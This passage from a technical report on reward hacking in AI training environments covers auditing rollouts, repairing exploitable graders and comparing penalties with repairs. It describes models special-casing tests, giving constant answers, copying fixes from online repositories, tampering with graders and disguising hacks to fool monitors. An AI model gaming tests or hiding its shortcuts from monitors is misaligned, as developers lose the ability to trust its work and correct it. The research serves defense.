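**Score clusters and top sessions** can reveal hacks that match no known pattern. Honest attempts at a hard task with graded scoring should get a range of scores. When a large share of sessions get exactly the same score, as in the interpreter environment where printing "error" earned most of the credit, many of them are probably giving a constant answer. The auditors also took the three best sessions from each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of files written and edited, and checked what it did. This check is good at catching cases such as a server supposedly written in Rust that only starts one written in Python.

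The last check works less well on pass-or-fail tasks. Every passing attempt at the Django task scores 1, so a cluster of 1s is normal, and choosing the "best" three from hundreds of passes is arbitrary. An auditor would need to compare the patches instead of the scores, or sample passing attempts at random.

General Reasoning confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it, which protects against errors in the extracted records. The short interval between rounds also limits the damage from any hack the checks can catch.

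Even so, coverage can be thin. A round of 10,000 sessions gives each environment an average of 68. If a model hacks an environment in 1% of attempts, there is only about a 50% chance that those 68 sessions include a hack. With 100,000 sessions, the average is 680 and at least one hack is almost certain, though the checks still have to detect it.

The sessions weren't evenly spread either, because General Reasoning's training software chose environments more often when their scores were changing quickly. A newly discovered hack can raise scores quickly, so the software might well choose the hackable environment more often. That would give auditors more examples to find, but it would also reinforce the hack faster. This is an inference from the selection method, and *Avalon-M1* doesn't report it happening.

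### Using models to read the rollouts

Rebuilding three sessions per environment means up to 441 reconstructions a round for General Reasoning, and would mean 9,000 for a suite of 3,000 environments. Beam's training produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. A person who read one every minute during working hours would need more than 800 years to read them all, so language models have to do most of the reading.

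Reviewers can't rely on the reward chart to find exploitable graders. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, points out that the reward goes up when a model games it, so a successful hack looks like progress. The guide recommends logging each component of the reward and the version of the code that calculated it. Developers can then see which component the model exploited, and after changing the grader they can rescore old attempts without running them again.

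Before training *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent then received all four attempts, with their patches, test results and full logs. It first worked out what a correct solution needed, then judged each attempt and compared its judgments with the grader's rewards. A passing attempt that it judged wrong suggested that the tests were too weak, while a failing attempt that it judged right suggested that the tests were too strict or the environment was broken.

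Reflection did something similar during training. If every attempt in a group failed, a model investigated whether the task was hard or broken. If some passed, a model checked whether those attempts had exploited gaps in the tests. Reflection also had human experts check how well some of its automated reviewers worked. A developer needs such human checks to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates in the triage example.

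When there is too much material for even a model to read carefully, a crude filter can first select what the model reads. Anthropic used one when it searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases of its models reaching the internet during evaluations or training. The filter looked for simple signs, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. Anthropic found the known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

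By then there were four known incidents. Anthropic's quick search in July had found three, but it had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also turned out to have internet access, and one of those transcripts contained the fourth. A detector can only flag transcripts it is given, so a developer also needs a complete list of environments and the runs that used them.

Transcripts can also persuade the models reading them. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it just the actions and their results.

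Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another incident, the same monitor caught an internal research model only because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm it was causing. The monitor flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. It was built mainly to catch sabotage, but a model reviewing training rollouts faces much the same problem, since a hack often comes with a confident explanation of why it is fine. Running the review both with and without the reasoning, and looking into any disagreement, seems worth the extra effort.

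### Who owns a flagged environment

Anthropic's freeze relied on environment owners to test and repair what they had built. That works when the owner is a colleague who can read the rollouts, but if an outside company built the environment, the people who know it best may have moved on to another customer's project. Anthropic doesn't say who acted as owner for the environments it had bought.

The developer has to be responsible for at least the decision to keep training on the environment, since only the developer can remove it from the run immediately. Assigning every purchased environment to a named employee who can make that decision would probably help. Otherwise, a flag on a vendor's environment may wait in the queue longer than a flag on one built in-house.

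It is harder to decide who should repair a faulty grader. The vendor knows the task but needs evidence of the fault, and the developer may not want to share rollouts from an unreleased model. The developer could instead send only the wrong solution, such as the patch that returns "memoryview", and the score it received. The vendor could then run the patch and see the problem without learning much about the model that wrote it.

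A buyer may not bother to have a cheap task fixed. Auriel W warns vendors that a bad environment can ruin a training run and that the buyer will then throw their work away. Discarding the work protects the current run, but the vendor learns little from it and could repeat the mistake in the next batch. Reflection instead worked with vendors to improve later tasks. When it found a new kind of flaw in a batch, it also expanded the definitions its automated checks used so that they could catch the same flaw in other vendors' work.

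### What a buyer could require on delivery

Reflection applied the same rules to purchased and synthetic terminal tasks, and those rules would make a reasonable minimum for a contract. Each task had to build and run in Reflection's system. The reference solution had to score 1.0 on all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to score 0.0 on all five. Reflection also checked for information that the model wasn't supposed to have.

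Repeating the runs helps find unreliable graders, but five runs can miss them. A grader that wrongly fails the reference solution 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five. Xiaomi required its coding tasks to give stable results over eight runs, which reduces that chance to 43%.

The only wrong answer these checks give the grader is an empty one. A buyer could therefore also ask for the results of attacks on the grader, including which model attacked it, what access that model had and how many attempts it made.

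Anthropic set a precedent for such terms after the July incidents. It asked its outside evaluators to adopt practices that include having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. These practices are for cyber evaluations, not purchased training environments, but a buyer could ask a vendor for similar testing with a public model.

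The buyer would still have to repeat the attacks with its own model, so the contract should also cover flaws that appear after delivery. It could require the vendor to fix a confirmed hack within a set time and report flaws that other customers find. It could also give the buyer the grader's source code and the right to change it. The right to change the code may matter most during a run, because a buyer that audits every few days won't want to wait two weeks for the vendor to fix one line of a test.

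## What it takes to repair an exploitable environment

The right to change a vendor's grader is useful only if the developer can change it without breaking it. A repair must stop the hack from earning reward while ensuring that correct solutions still earn it. Dan and colleagues use an ideal version of this standard, in which a valid task's grader accepts every solution that does what the instruction asks and rejects all others. Developers can't run every possible solution, so they test the hacks they know about and whatever correct solutions they have. Tencent's *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, which repairs graders during training, also checks that the instruction stays the same, since a repair could otherwise pass both tests by changing the task.

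The eight attempts at the Django task show why both conditions matter. One attempt fixes the bug, one returns the literal "memoryview", and six fail. The table gives each attempt's GRPO advantage under the original grader and after three possible repairs.

| Attempts | Original grader | Repair rejects only the hack | Repair rejects the hack and the honest fix | Repair rejects only the honest fix |
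|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest pass | +1.73 | +2.65 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 1 special-cased pass | +1.73 | −0.38 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 6 failures | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |

After a good repair, only the honest fix passes, so training reinforces it more strongly than before (+2.65). The hack gets −0.38, the same as any other failed attempt, so training now discourages it.

A repair discourages the hack only if at least one attempt in the group is an honest pass. If the model can't yet solve the task, a good repair gives every attempt 0, so training stops reinforcing the hack but doesn't discourage it.

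### Graders that reject everything

Zhong and colleagues automated repair with three AI agents. An attacker looks for a hack, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver passes. On KernelBench, a benchmark of fast GPU programs, they saved compute by running the reference solution in place of the solver. The task's instructions demonstrate the standard function for loading custom GPU code, but the reference solution doesn't use it. The fixers blocked that function along with the hacks, and the check missed this because the reference solution still passed.

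Zhong and colleagues later had a fixer relax the checks that were too strict and applied the same changes to graders from earlier rounds. The table shows how a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did against each version in 49 attacks and 49 honest attempts.

| Grader | Attacks that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 61% | 98% |
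| Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 98% |

In round 5, the grader blocked attacks mostly by rejecting everything, so it looked fixed when tested only with attacks. Most of the attacks worked again once it accepted honest solutions. By round 8, the fixers had added enough real defenses that relaxing the grader no longer made the attacks work again.

In round 11, one fixer noticed the problem without help when it tried an ordinary solution on its own grader and saw it fail. It narrowed the check responsible, which raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 94%. But the fixers shared their defenses across tasks, and over the next two rounds the system copied the stricter check back in from other tasks, which returned the pass rate to 0%.

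Using an AI solver reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhong and colleagues used one on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The share of attacks that passed fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. For a task that involves debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with a reference. The test blocks programs that fake convergence, but it also rejects a reasonable solution that adds regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting.

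Some repairs prevent exploits with little effect on honest work. Thaman hardened a set of multi-step tasks and cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the files and paths involved in grading helped most, followed by giving the model access to fewer files. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a folder of grading data instead of searching a large log. With the folder gone, it solved the task honestly. These repairs restrict the model's access without adding requirements for the solution, which is probably why they reject so little correct work.

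### Limiting what the model can reach

*Avalon-M1* is the most detailed public account of repairing exploitable environments. General Reasoning merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments during the training run. It assumed that the model would use any capability an environment gave it, so it trusted nothing inside the sandbox.

The simplest fixes keep answers where the model can't reach them. Reference answers now stay on a server outside the sandbox, and feedback to the model contains only correctness, scores and counts. In environments where the model used to be able to find hidden tests, the harness now copies the tests into a randomly named folder when the model submits, then deletes them. For coding tasks, General Reasoning rebuilds each repository so that the model can't use its version history to reach anything later than the task's starting point.

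Files that the model can change need a different check. At setup, the server lists the build tools and graded inputs with each file's change time. Before giving credit, it lists them again and compares the two lists. A model that controls the sandbox can fake a file's modification time, but faking its change time would require permission to set the system clock, which the sandbox doesn't grant. The commands that produce the lists run inside the sandbox, so a model that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could hide its changes. General Reasoning hasn't seen this happen, and its log of every command, kept outside the sandbox, should reveal an attempt.

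Dan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by grading the model's patch outside the sandbox where the model worked. SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the tests in that same sandbox, so a script could get full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed a pass. The new harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the task and runs the tests there. When Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling couldn't download a dependency, they sometimes built a fake one outside their patch. These attempts passed in the model's own sandbox but failed in the fresh copy. A fake inside the patch would be copied over with it, so Dan and colleagues look for those separately.

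Running a program in a fresh container also doesn't show that it meets the task's requirements. In environments that require a system written from scratch, a model can build someone else's interpreter into its program, which will run just as well in a fresh container. General Reasoning therefore checks the source code and the build. For Rust, the build rejects code that switches off the language's safety checks, and the finished program can include only approved libraries and no functions that start other programs. OCaml has no setting that bans unsafe code, so General Reasoning had to write different checks for it.

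General Reasoning rejected a design in which the grader would give no score whenever its restricted sandbox failed to start, because this defense would have created a new weakness. A model could have deliberately disabled the restrictions and turned any bad grade into an error, which ends the session without a score. Instead, the grader records the failure as information and continues, while the build checks provide most of the protection.

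Network access is harder to settle with one rule. Dan and colleagues allow the model's sandbox to contact only the model itself while it works. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs had contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 had downloaded the task's own repository. Other tasks need the internet to install packages or download trained models, so General Reasoning filters their requests by site, path and type, and blocks whatever the rules don't allow. Setup can run under looser rules, but before the model's first command, the stricter rules take effect and all earlier connections close.

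These rules have to fit the task because an ordinary package service can also supply the answer. For example, the public service that distributes Go packages provides later versions of the repository a task comes from, which contain the fix. Copies of that repository under other owners contain it too. The rules for those tasks first block the repository and its copies, then allow other packages.

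### Correcting scores for chance

Keeping answers out of reach doesn't help when a program can earn a good score by always giving the same one. Several *Avalon-M1* repairs fix this with a statistic called Youden's J. For a program that has to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, it is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of valid inputs that the program accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. J is their sum minus 1, so a perfect program scores 1. The table compares J with the cryptography environment's original rule, which multiplied the two shares.

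| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time on each kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A constant answer has a J of 0 whatever the mix of cases. The graphics driver that rejected every shader was right on 93% of the visible compilation cases, but its J would be 0, because its specificity of 1 plus its sensitivity of 0, minus 1, is 0.

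J can be negative, and a grader that rounds negative scores up to 0 brings part of the problem back. Suppose a group contains one valid and one invalid input. A coin-flipping program gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1), and one right otherwise (J = 0). Its average score is 0, but rounding −1 up to 0 raises it to 0.25, the same as under the old rule. This is much less of a problem with larger groups because a coin-flipping program's J tends to be closer to 0.

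In prediction tasks, where scoring doesn't involve accepting and rejecting, General Reasoning set the zero point at the score of a trivial prediction, such as the average. In some other tasks of this kind, credit for the easy cases now depends on how many harder ones the program gets right. General Reasoning also added permanent tests confirming that programs score about zero if they always pass, always fail, return nothing or repeat one answer. If a later change to the scoring rule rewarded doing nothing, a test would fail before the change reached training.

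The same statistic can describe a grader, with correct solutions in place of valid inputs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that when a grader's J is zero or below, more training won't help and may make the model worse. When J is above zero, grading errors mostly slow learning. If the KernelBench attacks count as wrong solutions and the honest attempts as correct ones, the original grader had a J of 0.98 − 0.76 = 0.22. The strict version from round 8 rejected everything, which is also a constant answer, so its J was 0. The relaxed version reached 0.98.

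A high J isn't enough to approve a repair. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that J and overall error rates are poor predictors of how training will go, because they don't capture whether the errors are systematic. A grader could reject 99 of 100 wrong solutions and always accept the other one. Its J would be high at the start of training, but the model could learn to produce that one wrong solution every time.

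### Hacks that move to another route

General Reasoning found that when it blocked one way to hack an environment, models often found another. After it removed later version history from the OpenSWE coding tasks, an audit of 66 sessions found that the model had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of them. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The repair had worked as intended, but training on those tasks still mostly reinforced copying, because the 24 sessions earned nearly nine tenths of all the reward in the sample.

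According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed the usual links to later versions of the code before training. As the model became more capable later in training, it found new ways to reconnect to the online repository or download the fix. The model needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it on but blocked any command that combined a repository link with a tool for network access, and told the model why. After reading a selection of attempts, the team reported that this effectively eliminated the hacking.

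That is encouraging, but a rule that looks for certain text in a command is probably easier to get around than one that controls the network connection. For example, a model could get the same code through a package service without using a repository link. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to the model, but the network rule still blocked it.

Attackers can switch to another exploit after a fix partly because many tasks have more than one. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires the model to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Their attackers passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display, and by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would block only the last method.

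A repair can also fail because it blocks only one form of a hack. In the *Avalon-M1* compiler environment, changing the names and spacing in the test programs didn't stop one agent's table of stored outputs from working. General Reasoning then tried deeper changes, such as writing numbers differently and adding redundant parentheses, which made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs. But a more careful agent could build a table that ignores those changes too. General Reasoning regards generating new test programs for every build as the complete fix, because an agent can't store outputs for programs that don't exist yet.

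*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside coding. The study extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments and patched loopholes during training. In environments about pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the model adapted to the wording of each patch and kept the underlying exploit. Many patches had restricted the expression that earned reward without fixing what made the exploit possible. Later versions of the exploit often scored lower but looked more legitimate, so they could be harder for a reviewer to spot.

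General Reasoning advises developers to "close the property, not the symptom". For the OpenSWE tasks, the property is that the model can't obtain the fix from anywhere, and the version history is only one possible source. A developer who writes down the property before starting a repair can check each route to the fix against it, including routes no model has used yet.

A few days without hacking after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked, especially on hard tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes a pattern in which a model tries to tamper with its grader, fails, stops trying for a while and later succeeds. This happens most readily when honest reward is scarce.

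Zeng and colleagues recommend repeating the attack after each repair, because blocking one exploit can leave others open. Rajan reports that when Zeng's team did this, Claude Opus 5's success in attacking Terminal-Bench fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. A model that hacks at the lower rate will still produce at least one hack in most groups of 16 attempts.

A few tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader alone. One Terminal-Bench task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The developer would have to give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

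### Checking a repair by running it

Rajan had one language model write missing tests and another decide whether they worked, using 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had gone to repair, eight of which were actually hackable. Of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Rajan also examined six tests from a separate run that had rejected the reference solution, and each had an ordinary mistake. For example, one expected a Django function that encodes special characters to decode them.

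Adding such a test to a grader is worse than leaving the grader alone, because no correct solution can pass. Only a hack can then earn reward, as in the impossible integral task.

In a run without any check against the reference solution, the model used to judge the repairs rated seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the tests and could confirm only one of those repairs. Across four versions of the experiment, the model classified a test as blocking a hack 92 times, and running the code could confirm or refute 61 of those judgments.

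| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passed and hack failed, as the judge said | 31 |
| Reference solution failed | 14 |
| Reference solution and hack both passed | 16 |

Running each test on the reference solution first removes the 14 cases where correct work fails, but not the 16 where the test does nothing, so 16 of the judge's 42 remaining verdicts (38%) were still wrong. Catching these requires running the hack too. The sample has only eight tasks, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere, but running two solutions takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on a judge's verdict.

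The software that checks repairs can also fail. Rajan found that part of the repair system had been reading hacks from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 targets were the wrong patches. Another script applied whatever parts of a patch fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, so a repair could look successful when the hack had failed only because part of it was missing. Neither fault produced an error message.

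Rajan's later results, with every test checked by running it, are much better. Of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data, 290 (about 90%) now have a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. Rajan also wrote a working test for each of the 23 hackable tasks found in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the one confirmed repair in seven. The earlier experiment counted a task as repaired only if tests blocked every confirmed hack on it, while here each test has to block only one wrong patch, and other wrong patches might still pass. Rajan also relied on models to decide which patches were wrong.

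A new test that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions, as the KernelBench repairs showed. Rajan ran new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on 437 patches that had passed the original graders, and the tests rejected 31. Rajan had already confirmed that 12 of these were wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some may be correct. Before using a new test in training, a developer should probably run it on a varied set of solutions and read the ones it newly rejects.

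Dan and colleagues checked their changes to instructions more strictly. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone, and they accepted the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because the reference solution can't reveal a requirement missing from the instruction, since its author either already knew what the tests checked or wrote the work the tests were based on.

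One task, for instance, asks for a list of installed Mac applications. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test expects "Sample", but the instruction led models to return "Sample.app". The engineers revised the instruction to say that the ".app" ending should be removed, and all five systems tested then solved the task. They didn't change the test to accept either name because they had decided never to alter a test to match an instruction, since that changes what the task measures.

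### What repairs cost

The best figures on human effort also come from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 original tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480 (66%). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

Dividing 404 hours by 480 tasks gives about 50 minutes each, but a difficult repair probably took longer. The engineers' main job was to rule on the 200 tasks that AI audits had flagged in the last round, or about two hours per flagged task. Many of the other repairs were small changes to grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole repository's.

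If audits flagged the same share of DeepSeek's 85,267 tasks, they would produce about 23,000 flags. At two hours each, one person would need roughly 23 years to rule on them by hand. Two hours of a specialist's time could easily cost more than a task bought for $200, so discarding the task may be the sensible choice.

The engineers spent most of their hours fixing tasks that rejected correct work, and they discarded tasks with thin tests instead of writing new tests. This helps explain how Rajan could still hack 23 of 100 tasks after the repairs.

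Writing tests by machine costs far less than writing them by hand. Rajan's repair run on 11 tasks, including the check against the reference solution, cost $3.60 in model calls. An audit of 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, which found nine wrong fixes and produced a working test for each, cost $2.51. Neither figure includes Rajan's time or the computers that ran the tests. Some repairs need an expert regardless of budget. For example, one science grader accepts a map whose values are all too large by a factor of 1.34, and fixing the grader means deciding how much error a legitimate method may produce.

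Repairing each task takes much less work when tasks share a grader. By the end of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench run, the grader for the first task contained defenses from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer had written. Each defense had to be discovered only once to protect all 100 tasks. Thin tests need separate repairs for each task, because a test for Django's handling of a memoryview doesn't help with other bugs.

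## Repairing the environment compared with penalizing the model

A developer who discovers halfway through a training run that a model is special-casing tests often can't tell which graders reinforced this, and finding and repairing them may take weeks. Other responses are faster. The developer can penalize attempts that look like hacks, leave them out of the update, or remove the tasks where they occur. The developer can also tell the model during training that hacking is allowed (inoculation prompting), or add environments that reward the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle.

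The table shows the GRPO advantages for the group of eight attempts at the Django task under most of these responses, assuming the developer detects hacks perfectly.

| Response | Honest pass | Special-cased pass | 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalize the hack by setting its reward to 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Leave the hack out of the update | +2.45 | none | −0.41 |
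| Remove the task | none | none | none |
| Repair the grader | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Tell the model that hacking is allowed | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Leaving the hack out means recalculating the advantages from the other seven attempts. A repair takes effect only when the task is next sampled, so the hack that triggered the repair keeps its reward. Inoculation prompting doesn't change the advantages, but the model learns the hack as a response to a prompt that permits it.

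With a perfect detector, penalizing hacks trains the model exactly as a good repair would. Real detectors make mistakes, though, and a penalty requires detecting the hack every time it occurs, while a repair requires detecting it only once. If a detector misses half of all hacks at random, half of them still earn full reward under a penalty. The chance that it misses five in a row, leaving the grader unrepaired, is only about 3%. Neither approach helps with a kind of hack that the detector always misses.

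### Tencent's experiment

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* compares several of these responses directly. Tencent trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 160 steps on 256 Python repositories, with 256 attempts per step. It planted eight kinds of flaw in the repositories, such as test files the model could edit and expected answers it could read. Before reinforcement learning began, it also fine-tuned the model on 11,000 example solutions, including 3,000 hacks, so that the model would already know how to cheat.

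In two of the runs, a larger language model judged whether each attempt was a hack. Other runs used execution checks, which examine what the code does rather than the model's description of it. These checks flag a passing attempt if it edits protected files, reads stored answers, interferes with how the tests compare values, or behaves differently when rerun in a clean sandbox.

| Response | Hacking during training | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
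|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge that reads only the code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from execution checks | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Leave flagged attempts out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair flagged environments | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

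The first column of figures is cumulative over all 160 steps. Pass@8 is the share of 120 new tasks that the model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts. Tencent left the flaws in these tasks, so the model could still have hacked them. Before reinforcement learning, the model's Pass@8 was 24.2%, so training without any response to hacking made it slightly worse at honest work.

The penalty from execution checks cut hacking to about 57 of the run's 40,960 attempts, compared with about 25 for repair, and the model didn't hack the new tasks at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence against penalizing written reasoning, but not against penalties in general.

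Repairing the environment did better than penalizing the model mainly on honest problem solving. The run with the repaired environment solved 56 of the 120 new tasks, and the run with the execution-based penalty solved 46. Tencent attributes the gap to false alarms. Correct but slow programs timed out in the clean sandbox and lost their reward, and the penalty hit more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. The judge that read only the code also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging 5.6% of valid solutions. Because real hacks had become so rare, it penalized about 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught.

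Removing flagged tasks went badly because a single false alarm could remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of valid solutions, a task with 16 valid attempts has a 56% chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55, Tencent's rule had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and the model was still hacking in 69% of its attempts at the end of the run. A developer who confirmed each flag and returned sound tasks to training would lose far fewer, so this result is little evidence of how well careful removal works.

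Leaving out only the flagged attempts kept every task in training and nearly eliminated hacking. But in 18.2% of groups, mostly on hard tasks, it left no differences in reward for the model to learn from. If the only passing attempts are hacks, all the remaining attempts are failures.

### The three gates a repair must pass

In the repair run, a flagged hack kept its reward, so the model gained nothing by disguising it. The flag instead sent the environment to a repair agent, which had up to three tries at writing a patch. Each patch had to pass three gates:

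1. The task's instruction, its function signatures and the tests that already count toward the score must stay intact.
2. The hack that triggered the repair must now fail.
3. The reference solution must still pass, along with earlier solutions that passed without raising a flag.

If no patch passes all three gates, the environment stays unchanged. This protects correct solutions that the detector flags by mistake. A patch can pass the second gate only if it makes the flagged solution fail, and the third only if it lets other correct solutions pass. No patch can do both if the grader gives all correct solutions the same result. In two of Tencent's repair runs, false alarms triggered 448 repairs, and the gates rejected every one.

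That guarantee depends on the grader treating all correct solutions alike, and graders don't always do so. The hardened KernelBench graders accepted the reference solution but rejected a standard way of loading GPU code. A patch with this kind of flaw could pass all three gates and still reject correct solutions. Saving many earlier solutions makes this less likely, especially if they solve the task in different ways.

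The repairs also took only about half an hour of GPU time in total. The agent wrote 11 patches directly, and the system copied their changes to other repositories 341 times. Copying worked because each planted flaw appeared in 32 repositories.

Thin tests were a harder problem. Tencent ran a separate experiment on 32 repositories where the harness was secure but the tests covered only two or three examples. One task was a calculation on a whole number, and its examples used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, but the correct answer for 15 is 5.

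The execution checks detected few of these hacks because the code didn't touch any protected files. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1% only when Tencent also compared the passing solutions with each other on new inputs and added tests where they disagreed. Pass@8 was 35.0% with or without this comparison, so reducing hacking had no visible effect on legitimate problem solving, at least over a short run of 60 steps.

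### How much depends on timing

Tencent also tried making all the repairs before training. The repair agent fixed only nine of the 256 repositories, because the untrained model found few of the hacks that appeared later, and hacking reached 37.2%. When Tencent copied the early repairs to similar repositories, they protected 192 of them, hacking fell to 0.05%, and Pass@8 rose to 41.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from fixing each flaw everywhere it occurs, even if the repairs happen before training. Repairing during the run helped with flaws that the first search had missed.

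Late repair did not stop the model from hacking where flaws remained. Tencent took a model that had already learned to hack under the reasoning-based penalty, then trained it for another 80 steps while repairing its environments. Hacking during training fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the same model hacked 85.7% of the time on new tasks with the flaws still in place.

The model had stopped hacking where hacking no longer earned reward, but it still tended to hack elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the training curve would have thought the problem was solved. Once a hack is common, the developer may therefore need to both repair the environments and return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

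These results come from a model much smaller than those frontier developers train. The model had been fine-tuned to hack, and Tencent had planted the flaws it exploited. The execution checks also closely match those flaws. They caught all 731 hacks of two kinds absent from the model's training, but those hacks also involved reading stored answers. Tencent's tasks involve a single edit to a repository rather than hundreds of steps with a computer.

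Each condition also had only one training run, and all the runs used the same random seed. In Tencent's statistical tests, repair did better than the execution-based penalty (p = 0.015) and better than leaving out flagged attempts (p = 0.043), but the tests account for variation between tasks, not between training runs. The difference between 37% and 0.06% hacking is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 46.7% and 40.0% on new tasks could easily shrink or disappear with more runs.

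### Penalties that teach a model to hide

The reasoning-based penalty failed because the model learned to describe its hacks as something else. In one attempt, it loaded the stored answers and called this "cache preheating", a real technique for making programs faster. After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of hacks. The share of passing attempts whose code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. When Tencent removed the comments from the same code, the judge recognized many more of the hacks.

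*CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) warned that penalizing a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its hacks.

Google later produced the effect by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

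Meanwhile, solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. If these features track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had decreased.

Google also looked at a comparable run where the penalty's input no longer included the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect on a large run could be weaker or stronger.

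Google's stated policy is to avoid using its monitors' output as a training signal. It does use that output to harden environments, according to a passage of the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Tencent's repair run similarly used its detector to choose what to fix, and the detector had no direct effect on the reward.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't completely solve the problem. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning. In their coding environment, the model could pass the tests by redefining the function that runs them. They tried penalties from a language-model judge and from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and ran each condition with ten seeds. Most of the penalized runs still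 ended in hacking.

When trained against the judge, the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks followed by an explanation block rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. A few hacks printed "All tests passed!" When trained against the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed so that the probe missed more.

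Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors by taking the correct answers and randomly making some of them wrong. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. The model couldn't exploit the random errors because they followed no pattern. Against the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honest work earned more even though the monitor missed some hacks. A real monitor's errors do follow patterns, and a model that finds one can earn full reward almost every time.

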